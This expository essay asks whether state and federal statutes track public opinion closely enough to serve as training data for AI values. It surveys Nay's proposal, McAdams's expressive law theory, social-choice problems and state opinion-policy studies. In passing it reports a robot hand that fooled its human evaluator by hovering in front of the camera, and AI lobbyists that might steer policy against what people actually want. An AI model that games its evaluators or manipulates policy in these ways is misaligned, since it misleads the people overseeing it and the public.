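# Does Enacted Law Record Public Preferences Well Enough to Train AI Values?

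## The proposal to teach AI values from legislation

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act on the goals and values of the people they serve and affect. Some alignment researchers propose that AI systems should learn those values from the law, especially from statutes, the written laws that legislatures pass. They reason that voters elect legislators, and legislators who misjudge the voters risk losing their seats, so a country's statutes should form a running record of what its people approve and disapprove of. An AI system could read that entire record, which no person can. The merit of the proposal depends heavily on whether elections lead to statutes that match public opinion, which researchers can measure.

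John Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2023), a law-review article first circulated in 2022, is the fullest statement of the idea. Nay, then a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, argues that developers should align AI systems with democratically endorsed law and treat attempts to build in a code of ethics as secondary.

### Why the values have to come from somewhere

A designer who trains an AI system has to specify which results are good. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, the designer does this with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action the system might take in each situation it might meet. Nay observes that nobody can write this rule out in full because there are too many situations, and that a system that optimizes hard for the rewards it does get will sacrifice whatever the designer left out. He gives the example of a robot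 hand that researchers tried to train to grasp a ball. A human evaluator watched through a camera and rewarded what looked like success, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. Programmers can code even simple rules differently. In an experiment Nay cites, 52 programmers each turned ordinary speed limits into code, and the number and type of tickets their programs issued for the same driving data differed significantly.

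The alternative is a *value learner*, an AI system that infers what people want or approve of from data instead of getting a full list of rules. The designer supplies examples of what people chose, praised or forbade. The system adjusts until its predictions fit the examples, and then has to extend the pattern to new cases. Nay and Daily (2022), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Humans through Public Policy*, explain why law might work as training data by analogy with ordinary language models. A model trained to fill in missing words in sentences about what grows on trees gains usable knowledge of how apples relate to pears without being taught it directly. They suggest that a model trained on enough policy text may likewise learn what the policies are for, and apply that knowledge to tasks unrelated to policy.

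*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of systems like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly have people and other AI systems score outputs against a list of principles, which the company typically writes. Opinion surveys and datasets in which people label situations as ethical or unethical are other possible sources of data on values. Nay has the same complaint about all of these: nobody with any authority has combined the many individual views into one, which is a legislature's job.

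### What Nay claims for statutes

*Law Informs Code* draws on contract law and the law on fiduciaries (people such as trustees, who must put a client's interests before their own) to help an AI system serve its user. It draws on public law to keep the system from doing so at other people's expense. Nay describes public law as a knowledge base of democratically endorsed values, attached to particular actions in particular situations, and as "a high-fidelity lens on human societal values". The public-law training material would include a *legislative corpus*, a collection of enacted statutes, sometimes with bills and debates. It would also include court decisions, which can teach a system how to apply a directive, though statutes are the better source on what citizens value.

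Nay gives examples of what he expects a machine to learn from legislation. A ban on employment discrimination against LGBT workers may show that most people disapprove of such discrimination. A ban on using a phone while driving suggests that legislators consider it seriously risky, and a machine could infer from many such rules how much risk the public will accept for which benefits. A rule about which side of the road to drive on reveals no such attitudes, because it matters only that everyone uses the same side. Nay also suggests treating the drafting, passing and amending of a statute as a sequence of decisions, from which a machine could infer what citizens were implicitly rewarding.

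Nay's boldest claim is that statutes reflect public attitudes better than opinion polls do. The argument comes from the legal scholar Richard McAdams's theory that laws signal public attitudes. Under this theory, legislators gain by passing laws that fit real attitudes and risk their jobs when they guess wrong. A statute is therefore something like an average of the polls that legislators relied on, weighted by their expert opinion of each poll's reliability. Nay objects that polls themselves are unavailable at the local level, cover only mainstream issues, and give different results when the pollster changes the wording or the sample.

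If polls are missing on local and obscure questions, legislators have no polls to average there either, so they are guessing, and the statute can be no better than the guess. On mainstream issues legislators do have polls to average, but the value learner could read those polls itself and would hardly need the statute. The case for preferring statutes to polls therefore depends on whether legislators know something about their voters that pollsters miss, and whether they act on it, which are both questions of fact. Nay cites McAdams's theory when he ranks statutes above polls, but he gives no count of how often statutes and public opinion agree.

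Nay and Daily tested a system that read pending US bills and predicted, for each publicly traded company, which bills were relevant, whether they would help or hurt the company, how much they mattered and how likely they were to pass. They then sorted the predictions by political party and compared them with share prices from 2016, an election year. They reasonably call this a demonstration of policy "comprehension". But the test didn't measure whether the bills reflected public preferences, since the system could have done just as well on a bill that most voters opposed.

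Nay has a stronger case against using moral philosophy. Philosophers have no agreed theory precise enough to build into a machine, no body that can settle their disputes, and no procedure for revising the answer when views change. A legislature can amend a statute, and a system that tracks the statute book would then update too. He also argues that companies have a reason to deploy systems that know the law because they fear liability, whereas a system built to be as moral as possible may lose out in the market. Johnston (2023) goes further in *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, treating democratically developed law and consensus ethics as essentially equivalent and saying that both should reflect agreement among a significant majority of the people affected. The equivalence depends on that "should", which describes law as it would be if democracy worked as intended.

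### What Nay concedes

Nay acknowledges that law partly reflects "historically contingent political power" and so aggregates citizens' preferences imperfectly. Special interest groups can influence legislation, though he thinks it still largely reflects citizens' beliefs. Law doesn't address many things people value, and it is biased on some others. It is better for identifying what an AI system should avoid than for identifying goals worth pursuing. If governments grow more polarized along party lines, their laws could reflect what citizens want less and less accurately, although in a footnote he is encouraged by a series of bipartisan laws from the two years before he wrote. His article deals only with US law.

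Nay's shorter restatement, *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, still ranks statutes above polls. It calls public law "a lens" on society's values but no longer calls that lens high-fidelity, and it omits the earlier warning about polarization. These edits are too small to read much into, and they leave the central claim unchanged.

Nay concedes that some statutes reveal more about citizens than others, so he wants methods for weighting each part of the law by its "expressive power", which he calls an important open area. He gives no formula, but suggests that recent laws might count for more because they reflect more current opinion. The weights should also allow for historical injustice, which can keep an area of law from updating fast enough to express current views, and for whether marginalized groups had their views expressed at all. He points to research on fairness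 in machine learning for techniques, where engineers can correct a bias in the data before training, in the model during training, or in the predictions afterwards.

To know which statutes express public attitudes well, a researcher needs a measure of those attitudes other than the statutes. The obvious choice is the opinion survey, which is awkward for the proposal because Nay ranks surveys second to legislation.

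### Evidence, limit or model

People who want AI systems to use the law have three different uses in mind, and much of the disagreement about the idea comes from confusing them. A value learner could treat the ban on using a phone while driving as evidence that people think doing so is dangerous and wrong. An AI system could also treat the ban as a limit on its own conduct, and refuse to start a video call for someone who is driving. Or its designers could use the law as a model of reasoning, by studying how judges decide whether a phone in a dashboard cradle counts as "in use" and training the system to interpret its own vague instructions with the same care.

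Most current work defends using law either as a limit on AI systems or as a model for them. Kolt and colleagues, a group of seventeen legal scholars, computer scientists and philosophers, survey the field under the name "legal alignment" and divide it into three pathways. The first uses law as a limit by having AI systems comply with legal rules, so a coding agent building a website would respect copyright as a human developer must. The other two use law as a model. One borrows methods of interpretation, so a system told to "respect privacy" would look at similar past cases and the purpose of the instruction before deciding whether to unmask an anonymous account. The other borrows legal structures, such as the rules on when an employee must check with the employer.

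The proposal does not require statutes to match public opinion. Kolt and colleagues argue for it mainly on the grounds that democratic law is made through public and accountable procedures, which a company's in-house principles lack. They write that law "encodes only a small subset of a community's values" and that legal alignment is a lower bound, necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient. In one passage they say that law's legitimacy can also rest on social acceptance of its content, as society's best attempt to resolve its disagreements, but the rest of their argument does not depend on this claim.

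Law-following AI is a simpler proposal that treats law as a limit on what AI systems may do. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) worry that AI agents able to do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts could commit crimes and other legal wrongs just as competently, so they propose designing agents to obey the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that before a government hands power to such agents, it should verify that they will obey the law even when someone instructs them not to. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) report that more than forty scholars met over three days in August 2025 to discuss the idea. In the discussion below an earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe explained that he was not asking AI systems to follow every law. A critic replied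 that the real question was whether laws are the best way to encode what people want. This objection bears more on Nay than on O'Keefe, because a law-following agent can obey a speed limit whether or not drivers like it.

Using law as evidence of public preferences is the only one of the three uses that fails if statutes diverge from public opinion. Nay could partly appeal to legitimacy, as Kolt and colleagues do, because a properly enacted statute has authority over the conduct it covers, whether or not it is popular (how far that authority extends to unjust laws is an old dispute). But a value learner is meant to generalize beyond the cases in its data. Suppose it infers from a thousand statutes that the public cares little about privacy, and applies this to a situation that no legislature has ever considered. No one voted on that conclusion, so the only reason to rely on it is that it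 might be true.

### What "well enough" could mean

Political scientists use two measures to describe the fit between law and opinion. *Responsiveness* is a positive correlation between public support for a policy and its adoption. Town councils are responsive on leaf blowers if towns where more residents want a ban are more likely to have one. *Congruence* means that the policy in force, or a legislator's vote, matches what the majority wants. If 60 percent of a town's residents want the ban and the town has it, the town's policy is congruent.

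Policy can correlate strongly with public support and still often go against the majority. For example, if support for the ban in eight towns runs from 42 to 77 percent in steps of five points, and each council acts only when support passes 70 percent, two towns get a ban. The correlation between support and adoption is high, at about 0.76. But six towns have a majority for the ban, and four of them don't get one. Policy therefore matches the majority in only four of the eight towns, which is no better than chance. A value learner that took each ban as a sign of majority support would be right in both towns that have one. If it also took the absence of a ban as a sign of majority opposition, it would be wrong in four of the other six.

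How accurately statutes must reflect public preferences depends on what they are used for. At a minimum, a learner that reads them should predict public attitudes better than chance. That is worth establishing, but it is a low standard for a system that is supposed to take its values from what it learns.

Nay ranks polls second to statutes, which is harder to defend because it requires statutes to be better than the other sources a developer could use. Whether they are may well depend on the source. Statutes could be a better guide to public attitudes than the personal convictions of a few engineers but a worse one than a careful national survey, at least on the questions the survey covered.

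The most demanding standard is that the errors should not systematically favor particular groups. Suppose statutes misstate public opinion one time in three. If the errors are random, a learner with thousands of statutes can average much of the error away. But if they mostly favor landlords, each additional statute makes the learner more confident in the landlords' view, which it will also attribute to tenants. A legislative corpus could predict public opinion better than chance, and better on average than every other source, and still fail this standard.

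## Why a statute might reveal public attitudes

Nay relies on a theory that Richard McAdams, a law professor at the University of Chicago, developed for a different purpose, to explain why people obey laws that hardly anyone enforces. According to *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of one of his lectures, the usual explanations are deterrence, favored by economists, and legitimacy, favored by sociologists. McAdams thinks that people also obey because of what they learn from a law. He set out his theory in *An Attitudinal Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) and returned to it in a 2015 book, *The Expressive Powers of Law*, which is the version Nay quotes. *Expressive Law and the Americans with Disabilities Act* (Geisinger and Stein, 2016), a review of the book, quotes its summary of the mechanism: "law provides information; information changes beliefs;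 new beliefs change behavior".

### From elections to evidence

People care what others think of them and often misjudge it. A smoker who believes nobody minds will light up in a restaurant. If he discovers that most other diners object, he may stop, even if no inspector is present.

A smoker can infer from a smoking ban that his town probably dislikes smoking, because council members who vote against strong public feeling may lose their seats. That risk gives each member a much stronger reason to study what residents think than any one resident has. If members then vote accordingly, a ban is more likely in a town that dislikes smoking than in one that doesn't care. Nadler, in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups* (2017), makes a similar point about a seat-belt law. Citizens can learn from the new law what legislators collectively know about the risk and what other people generally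 think of driving without a belt.

McAdams puts numbers on the backwards step. Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.4 to the claim that the public strongly disapproves of some behavior. If the public does disapprove, the legislature has a 0.6 chance of banning the behavior. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.3, since legislatures ban things for other reasons too. The observer then hears that the legislature has passed a ban. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

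(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.42 ≈ 0.57.

Suppose the public strongly disapproves of 40 out of 100 behaviors. If the legislature bans 24 of those 40 and 18 of the other 60, then 24 of its 42 bans, or 57 percent, cover behaviors the public strongly disapproves of.

The size of the update depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the ratio is 0.6 to 0.3, or two. If the legislature were just as likely to pass the ban either way, say with a chance of 0.3, the result would be 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.18) = 0.4, which is the probability the observer started with. The same holds if both chances are 0.9, so laws from a legislature that passes many bills aren't necessarily good evidence of public attitudes.

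A ratio of two is enough for McAdams's purpose. He needs only a positive correlation between laws and attitudes, because even a small change in belief can affect whether some undecided people smoke. A value learner needs a much stronger correlation. If it took every ban in the example as a sign of strong disapproval, it would be wrong in 18 of 42 cases, or 43 percent of the time. For one ban to raise the probability of disapproval from 40 to 95 percent, the ban would have to be more than 28 times as likely when the public disapproves as when it doesn't.

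### Which laws carry the signal

McAdams's broader claim is that publicized laws track public opinion, because voters can punish legislators at the polls only for what they hear about.

The narrow claim is that opinion at least shapes laws that are symbolic, or that pass over the opposition of *organized interests* (firms, trade associations, unions and advocacy groups that try to influence law). A symbolic law moves little money, so no industry has much reason to pay for it or to fight it, and pleasing voters is the likeliest motive left. Laws that pass against organized opposition are good evidence for a different reason. Opposition makes any ban less likely, but it should do the most damage to bans that the public doesn't care about. Suppose it cuts the chance of a ban from 0.6 to 0.4 where the public strongly disapproves, and from 0.3 to 0.05 where it doesn't. The likelihood ratio rises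 from two to eight, and a ban now takes the observer from 40 percent to 84. (These figures are invented. The ratio rises whenever opposition cuts the chance of a ban by a larger proportion where the public doesn't strongly disapprove than where it does.)

The Endangered Species Act might qualify. Nay quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls it a symbol of a certain view of how people should relate to nature. The Act also restricts what landowners and developers may do, so it isn't merely symbolic. On McAdams's narrow claim, a value learner should weigh this sort of law heavily.

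McAdams admits that lobbies may fully control provisions that nobody notices. In the terms of the example, such a provision is equally likely to pass whatever the public thinks, so the likelihood ratio is one and the provision carries no information about public attitudes. This barely weakens his own theory, which can ignore obscure clauses because a smoker can't change his habits in response to a clause he has never heard of. But a machine that reads the entire statute book will include those clauses, and the promise of reading everything was a large part of the proposal's appeal.

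Publicity may also have less effect than the broad claim requires. Nadler cites research finding that people often know little about legal rules, even when they have reason to know them, and tend to assume the law is whatever they think it ought to be. A voter who wrongly believes that the law already agrees with him has no motive to punish anyone for it. She also cites evidence that current American doctrines of crime control do not accurately reflect the community's sense of justice. This is a problem for the broad claim because voters feel strongly about crime and candidates talk about it constantly. A defender of McAdams could answer that campaigns publicize slogans, while the doctrines that decide particular sentences are as obscure as anything in the tax code. That may be true, but it would mean that the publicized part of the law is rather small.

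### Small groups and large ones

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives the best-known reason to expect laws to depart from what most people want. Olson pointed out that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it. Suppose a tariff on sugar costs each of 100 million households $10 a year and brings each of a thousand growers $500,000 a year. Together the households lose $1 billion, and the growers gain half that. Yet no household will spend an afternoon fighting the tariff over $10. Even a household that cared more would be tempted to leave the work to others, since it would get the cheaper sugar whether or not it helped, and its contribution would make no visible difference. Growers are also tempted to free-ride, but there are few of them, each has a lot at stake, and each can see who isn't contributing.

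According to Olson, large groups usually overcome the problem only if they can compel people to contribute, as a union does when it makes membership a condition of the job, or offer members something that non-members can't get, such as cheap insurance. Consumers and taxpayers mostly can't do either.

Johnston describes law as the accumulated wisdom of crowds and holds that no minority, "however powerful", can game it for selfish ends. Olson argues nearly the opposite, that being a minority helps a group do so.

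McAdams could reply that voting takes much less effort than organizing. The households needn't form an association if a rival candidate finds the tariff, tells them about it and asks for their votes. This works if the candidate can get their attention and they will change their vote over $10. That seems plausible for a tariff that doubles the price of sugar, but much less so for one that adds a few cents. So Olson and McAdams can both be right about different laws. We would have to measure what share of laws fits each account, and how much influence lobbies have.

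Nay himself warns in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023) that AI systems may come to influence policy toward results that appear to match what people want but don't reflect their actual preferences. The law would then be less useful for teaching later AI systems societal values, and he regards it as the only democratically determined source of those values.

### Agendas, bundles and cycles

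Even without lobbying, honest legislators who know exactly what their voters want can pass laws that most of those voters would not have chosen, because someone else decides which bills come to a vote.

Suppose the fine for riding a scooter on the sidewalk is $20, the median legislator wants $50, and the committee chair wants $200. If the chair can bring one bill to the floor and forbid amendments, his best proposal is $79. The median legislator thinks $79 is $29 too high and $20 is $30 too low, so she votes yes, along with everyone who wants a higher fine than she does. The bill passes by a majority, although a majority would also have preferred $50 to $79. A chair who was happy with $20 would hold no vote, and the old fine would survive. In the US Congress, a bill must also get through two chambers and avoid a veto. Several people can therefore block a popular change, which tends to produce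 *status quo bias*, the tendency of existing policy to survive even when a majority wants it changed.

Another difficulty is that legislatures often bundle many unrelated provisions into one bill and hold a single vote on it. Imagine three regions of equal size that want subsidies for wheat, cotton and milk. Each region values its own subsidy at 5 and would pay 2 toward each of the others. If each subsidy gets its own vote, each fails two to one. A bill containing all three is worth 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 to each region, so it passes unanimously. A value learner that read the provisions one at a time would infer that the public favors each subsidy, when two-thirds of the public opposes each one. All three regions do prefer this law to no law, so the statute is good evidence of what people will accept as a package, and it even reflects what each region cares about most. But Nay wants to attach values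 to particular actions in particular situations, and a package is hard to use for that purpose.

Both of these problems assume that there is a majority preference for the law to miss. Kenneth Arrow, an economist, gave reasons to doubt even this in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). Suppose a legislature must choose whether to ban a drug, license it or leave it alone, and has three factions of equal size:

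- The first prefers a ban, then licensing, then leaving it alone.
- The second prefers licensing, then leaving it alone, then a ban.
- The third prefers leaving it alone, then a ban, then licensing, because it thinks a licensing office would be the worst of both worlds.

Two of the three factions prefer a ban to licensing, two prefer licensing to leaving the drug alone, and two prefer leaving it alone to a ban, so majority preference runs in a circle. If the chair holds two votes in sequence, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, the option he saves for last will win. Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings can always give a consistent overall ranking while also meeting a short list of conditions that look hard to reject, such as that no one person dictates the result.

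The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that if the result depends on the order of the votes, it makes little sense to call it the will of the people. The most that elections can do, he concluded, is let voters remove officials. If he is right, a value learner trained on statutes is meant to infer something that may not exist. An opinion survey wouldn't find it either, so his argument is not a reason to train AI systems on polls instead.

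How much this matters depends on how often cycles occur. They can't occur when there are only two options. They also can't occur when everyone's preferences fall along a single line, as they roughly do for the size of a fine, because then the middle voter's preferred option beats every other. They can occur when a legislature has to choose among three or more quite different policies.

### The legislature as a jury

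Nay also cites a second argument by McAdams for learning from statutes. In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and the Expressive Function of Law*, Dharmapala and McAdams (2003) argue that a legislature can know more than any of its members. Their example is again a ban on smoking in public, but this time the citizen learns about the harm of smoke rather than his neighbors' attitudes toward smoking.

The argument rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two answers, one of which is correct. If each member has the same chance of being right, better than one half, and the votes are independent, so that one member's being right gives no clue about the others, then the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group is. The probability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 55 percent of the time, a majority of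 three members is right about 57 percent of the time, and a majority of 435, the size of the US House of Representatives, is right about 98 percent of the time. Citizens could therefore learn from the House's vote that smoke is dangerous even if, as Dharmapala and McAdams stress, no single legislator is better informed than the citizens are.

Almost all of that gain comes from independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters rarely have it, even when they vote in secret and never speak to each other, because shared evidence tends to make them right or wrong together. If all 435 members rely on one report that is right 55 percent of the time, the chamber will also be right only 55 percent of the time. Party discipline has the same effect. Hawthorne's *Voting in Search of the Public Good* applies the theorem to legislators and is optimistic about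 the results. But it requires members to vote on their own best judgment and not with a bloc or faction, which doesn't describe most modern legislatures well.

The phrase "right 55 percent of the time" is also ambiguous. Edelman, in *On Legal Interpretations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, accepts the mathematics but shows that its meaning for law depends on the model of probability behind the claim that voters are more likely than not to be correct. Suppose legislators are right 65 percent of the time on three-quarters of questions and 25 percent of the time on the rest, where the evidence is misleading, for an average of 55 percent. A large chamber of independent voters will almost always be right on the easier questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones, so it will be right about 75 percent of the time overall, and adding members won't change that. The Stanford Encyclopedia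 recommends dropping the conclusion that huge groups are infallible and keeping the more modest one that larger groups tend to do better.

In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and the Expressive Function of Law*, Dharmapala and McAdams first assume that legislators vote sincerely, then consider strategic voting, lobbying, legislative institutions and members who care about the position they are seen to take. This last possibility makes it harder to use both of McAdams's arguments at once. In the attitudinal theory, legislators vote according to their voters' attitudes, whereas in the jury argument they vote on their own judgment of the facts. The more a legislator does of one, the less her vote reveals about the other, and a reader of the statute can't easily tell which she was doing.

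Another version of the jury argument would help Nay more. Suppose the question is whether most of the public disapproves of smoking in restaurants, and each legislator votes for the ban if she thinks it does. The statute would then pool hundreds of separate impressions of public feeling, gathered at town meetings and from constituents' letters, and might well be more accurate than a poll. But this requires the legislators to be estimating the same thing. *Is there an "informative" function of law?* (2018), a set of slides on an online experiment, lists identical preferences among the theorem's assumptions, along with two options, sincere votes and private information that is better than chance. Legislators have different voters to please, so a member from a tobacco-growing district and a member from a health-conscious city could both read their own districts correctly and still vote in opposite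 directions. If they all get their impressions from the same polls, their votes are also no longer independent.

### What the theories predict

If McAdams's broad claim is right, laws should be more common where public support for them is higher, and the relationship should be stronger on issues with high *salience*, meaning those that get a lot of public attention. If only his narrow claim is right, the relationship should be clear for symbolic laws and for laws that passed despite organized opposition, and weak for other laws. Either way, opinion should change before the law does. The order matters because a law can also change opinion. Geisinger and Stein describe how smoking laws probably helped to turn smoking from a glamorous habit into a dirty one. A survey taken ten years after a ban might find support for it only because the ban changed people's minds, so the result wouldn't show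 that legislators had followed public opinion.

Olson's theory predicts that when a small group with a lot to gain faces a large public with little to lose, the law will depart from public preferences in the small group's favor. A forecaster who knows what that group wants should then predict the law better than one who knows only what the public wants.

Under agenda control, majorities that like the existing law should nearly always keep it, while majorities that want a new one should often fail to get it. Laws should also change when someone else gains control of the agenda, even if public opinion hasn't changed. If bundling matters, provisions in large bills should match public opinion less well than similar provisions that passed on their own. Riker's cycles are harder to look for because most surveys offer a choice between two options, and a cycle needs at least three.

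The jury argument implies something about public opinion only if the question legislators are judging is what the public thinks. For example, a legislature that understood the dangers of smoke better than its voters did would pass laws that the voters opposed, and a comparison with surveys would count each of those laws as a failure.

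## State laws compared with majority opinion

The American states are a good place to test these predictions. Fifty legislatures decide many of the same questions, such as whether to allow medical marijuana, and both the laws and the voters differ from state to state. The laws are easy to look up, but voters' opinions are harder to measure, because a national survey of a thousand people will include about two from Wyoming.

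Older studies used general ideology instead of opinion on specific policies. In *Statehouse Democracy* (1993), Robert Erikson, Gerald Wright and John McIver found that states whose residents describe themselves as more liberal have more liberal policies overall. That is good evidence of responsiveness, but it can't establish congruence, because ideology and policy have no common scale. Erikson, Wright and McIver acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether any particular state's policies were more liberal or more conservative than its voters wanted. Answering that requires data on each state's opinion of each policy.

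### Estimating opinion state by state

The usual method is now multilevel regression and poststratification, or *MRP*, which estimates local opinion from national surveys and census data. Hare and Monogan (2018), in *The democratic deficit on salient issues*, used it on a 2014 survey that put each question to a thousand people. It works like this:

1. Ask a national sample whether they favor the policy, and record each person's state, race, sex, age and education.
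2. Fit a model that predicts a person's answer from those traits and from facts about the state. Hare and Monogan used Barack Obama's share of the state's vote in 2012 and the percentage of residents who were evangelical or Mormon. The model also lets a state depart from what these facts predict, and does so more readily when the survey reached more people there.
3. Use the model to predict support among every type of person in every state, including types the survey never reached, such as young black men with a college degree in Wyoming.
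4. Weight each prediction by the number of such people in the state according to the census, and add up the results.

Suppose the model used only education and predicted that 70 percent of graduates and 50 percent of everyone else support a policy. Its estimate of support would be 56 percent (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50) in a state where 30 percent of adults are graduates, and 60 percent in a state where half are.

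Because only two respondents came from Wyoming, the state's estimate mostly reflects how similar people elsewhere answered, adjusted for Wyoming's voting patterns and religious practice. Hare and Monogan cite research showing that MRP works best when facts about the state predict opinion well. An error of a few points can misidentify the majority position if true support is 51 percent, but not if it is 75 percent.

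### Thirty-nine policies

The best-known study to use MRP in this way is *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips. They estimated public support in every state for 39 policies in eight areas: abortion, education, electoral reform, gambling, gay rights, health care, immigration and law enforcement. They then checked which of these policies each state had, mostly as of 2008.

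Lax and Phillips found that state policy responded strongly to public opinion. The more a state's residents supported a policy, the more likely the state was to have it, even after accounting for other influences. But policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, and even large majorities got their way less than 60 percent of the time. MRP is unlikely to misidentify the majority side when the majority is large, so estimation error probably doesn't explain that last figure.

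The states varied widely. California's policies matched majority opinion on about 27 of the 39 policies (69 percent), and Wyoming's on about 13 (33 percent). A value learner that inferred majority opinion in Wyoming from the state's policies would be wrong about two-thirds of the time, more often than if it assumed the opposite of each policy.

Matsusaka (2010), in *Popular Control of Public Policy*, had already reached a similar result with a cruder method. Across 500 pairs of states and issues, the state had the policy its majority preferred 59 percent of the time. Matsusaka took ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether to limit legislators' terms, from a national election survey between 1988 and 2004, and pooled each state's respondents across the years. About a third of the pairs had few or no respondents, so he estimated opinion in those from the state's general ideology. He also concedes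 that the survey was not designed to represent individual states.

Matsusaka also looked for conditions that improve the match. It was 18 to 19 percent better in states where citizens can put their own laws on the ballot, and 11 to 13 percent better where judges must stand for re-election. Limits on campaign contributions and public funding of campaigns made no detectable difference. These findings might help set the weights Nay wants to attach to different parts of the law, since they suggest trusting some states' statutes more than others, but they may not be stable enough for that. In Hare and Monogan's analysis of seven issues, states with citizen initiatives had an advantage in the 2008 data, but by 2014 it was too small to distinguish from chance.

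### Two dollars short

On most issues, researchers can tell only whether a state has the policy that the majority wants. The minimum wage is an exception because voters' preferences and the law are both in dollars. *Responsiveness without Representation* (Simonovits, Guess and Nagler, 2019) estimated the minimum wage that people in each state wanted and compared it with the legal one. States whose residents wanted a higher minimum generally had a higher one. But in every state the legal minimum was lower than residents wanted, by about two dollars on average. The Concord Monitor quotes another finding from the same work, that the shortfall was $2.56 in states without direct democracy and 90 cents smaller in states with it.

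An AI trained on these minimum wage laws could rank the states fairly well by how high a minimum their people wanted. But if it treated each state's legal minimum as the wage its people wanted, it would underestimate that wage in every state, and averaging across states wouldn't correct the error.

The gap has also lasted. Simonovits and Bor (2023), in *Stability and change in the opinion–policy relationship*, repeated the comparison for 2014, 2016, 2019 and 2021. Over that period, people increasingly favored higher minimum wages, and legal minimums rose about as fast on average, so they stayed about as far behind. Many states fell further behind, while others closed the gap by raising their minimum more than opinion had risen. According to Dube, in *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade*, 30 states have gone above the federal minimum since 2013, and the other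 20 have stayed at $7.25, the federal figure since 2009. Letting local governments set the minimum doesn't reliably bring the law in line with opinion. Simonovits and Payson (2023), in *Locally Controlled Minimum Wages Leapfrog Public Preferences*, found that local minimum wages tend to be higher than residents want.

A defender of statutes might answer that voters would ask for a lower minimum wage than they do now if they knew as much as legislators do about how raising it affects employment. This may be true in some states, but a law based on that knowledge would record the legislators' judgment of the facts instead of public attitudes, as in the jury argument.

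### Immigration and health care

Hare and Monogan returned to seven of Lax and Phillips's 39 policies, four on immigration and three on health, with new opinion data and the laws of 2014. (E-Verify is a system for checking whether a worker may legally take a job.)

| Policy | Average support across states | States with a majority in favor | States with the policy | States where policy matched the majority |
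|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual education | 16% | 0 | 10 | 80% |
| Driver's licenses for undocumented immigrants | 27% | 0 | 10 | 80% |
| Public health insurance for children in a family of four earning $60,000 | 52% | 32 | 27 | 66% |
| Medical marijuana | 74% | 50 | 23 | 46% |
| Mandatory E-Verify checks by public or private employers | 86% | 50 | 19 | 38% |
| In-state tuition for children of undocumented immigrants | 63% | 50 | 17 | 34% |
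| Doctor-assisted suicide | 61% | 44 | 5 | 22% |

Overall, state laws matched majority opinion 52 percent of the time. A model that estimated public support by counting the states with each law would show Americans almost evenly split on medical marijuana, when about three-quarters supported it, and mostly opposed to mandatory E-Verify checks, when nearly everyone favored them. These errors have no consistent political direction. E-Verify requirements, a conservative policy, and in-state tuition, a liberal one, were both much more popular than the number of states with them would suggest.

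The table also allows a rough test of the prediction that majorities keep laws they like more easily than they get laws they want. In each of the 350 pairs of a state and an issue, a majority either favors or opposes the policy. Majorities against a policy got their way in 98 of 124 cases (79 percent), compared with 85 of 226 (38 percent) for majorities in favor. This large difference is in the expected direction, although the comparison simplifies by treating the absence of a policy as the status quo. Inertia doesn't explain everything, since in 26 cases a state had a policy that most of its residents opposed. Twenty of these involved driver's licenses or bilingual education.

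### Does attention help?

McAdams's broad claim implies that laws should follow opinion more closely on highly salient issues. Lax and Phillips compared issues with one another and found that policy was more responsive to opinion, and more congruent with it, on issues that got more newspaper coverage.

Hare and Monogan asked whether the same thing happens over time. Between 2008 and 2014, the number of *New York Times* stories on the relevant health policies rose by 35 percent and on the immigration policies by 26 percent. Over the same period, the match between policy and opinion on the seven issues rose from 42 to 52 percent. States that came into line with their voters tended to have larger majorities for the change, as expected if legislators paid attention to opinion.

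This evidence is weak, as they acknowledge. They had data for only two points in time and no comparison group of issues that the press ignored. Some of the change had little to do with legislators. Average support for covering children in a family earning $60,000 rose from 36 to 52 percent, probably because inflation had made $60,000 worth less, so a state that already covered such families could come to match its majority without changing its law. Average support for assisted suicide rose from 49 to 61 percent, but only five states allowed it in 2014, and the match between law and opinion got worse.

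Hare and Monogan also cite earlier research suggesting that policy follows opinion best on "easy" issues such as the death penalty, on which people can form a view without much background knowledge. On a harder issue, universal health insurance, the preferences of political elites mattered more. If this pattern is general, it is a problem for an AI trained on whole statute books, which mostly cover hard issues. In a student thesis on eight state policies between 2018 and 2022, Persano likewise found that policy was most responsive to opinion on prominent moral questions such as abortion and gun control.

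Still, a prominent moral issue can have laws that few people want. In 2022 the US Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision returned abortion policy to the states, partly because the Court held that the people should decide it. *Power to the people?* (2025), a preprint based on a large 2024 survey, compares the limits that residents of each state preferred with the limits in force. Opinion in the states converged on a cutoff between 12 and 20 weeks of pregnancy. State laws ranged from total bans to limits at viability, the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb, and some states had no limit. Responsiveness may still be strong, since the states with bans may well be the ones where people prefer earlier cutoffs, but the laws differ far more from state to state than opinion does.

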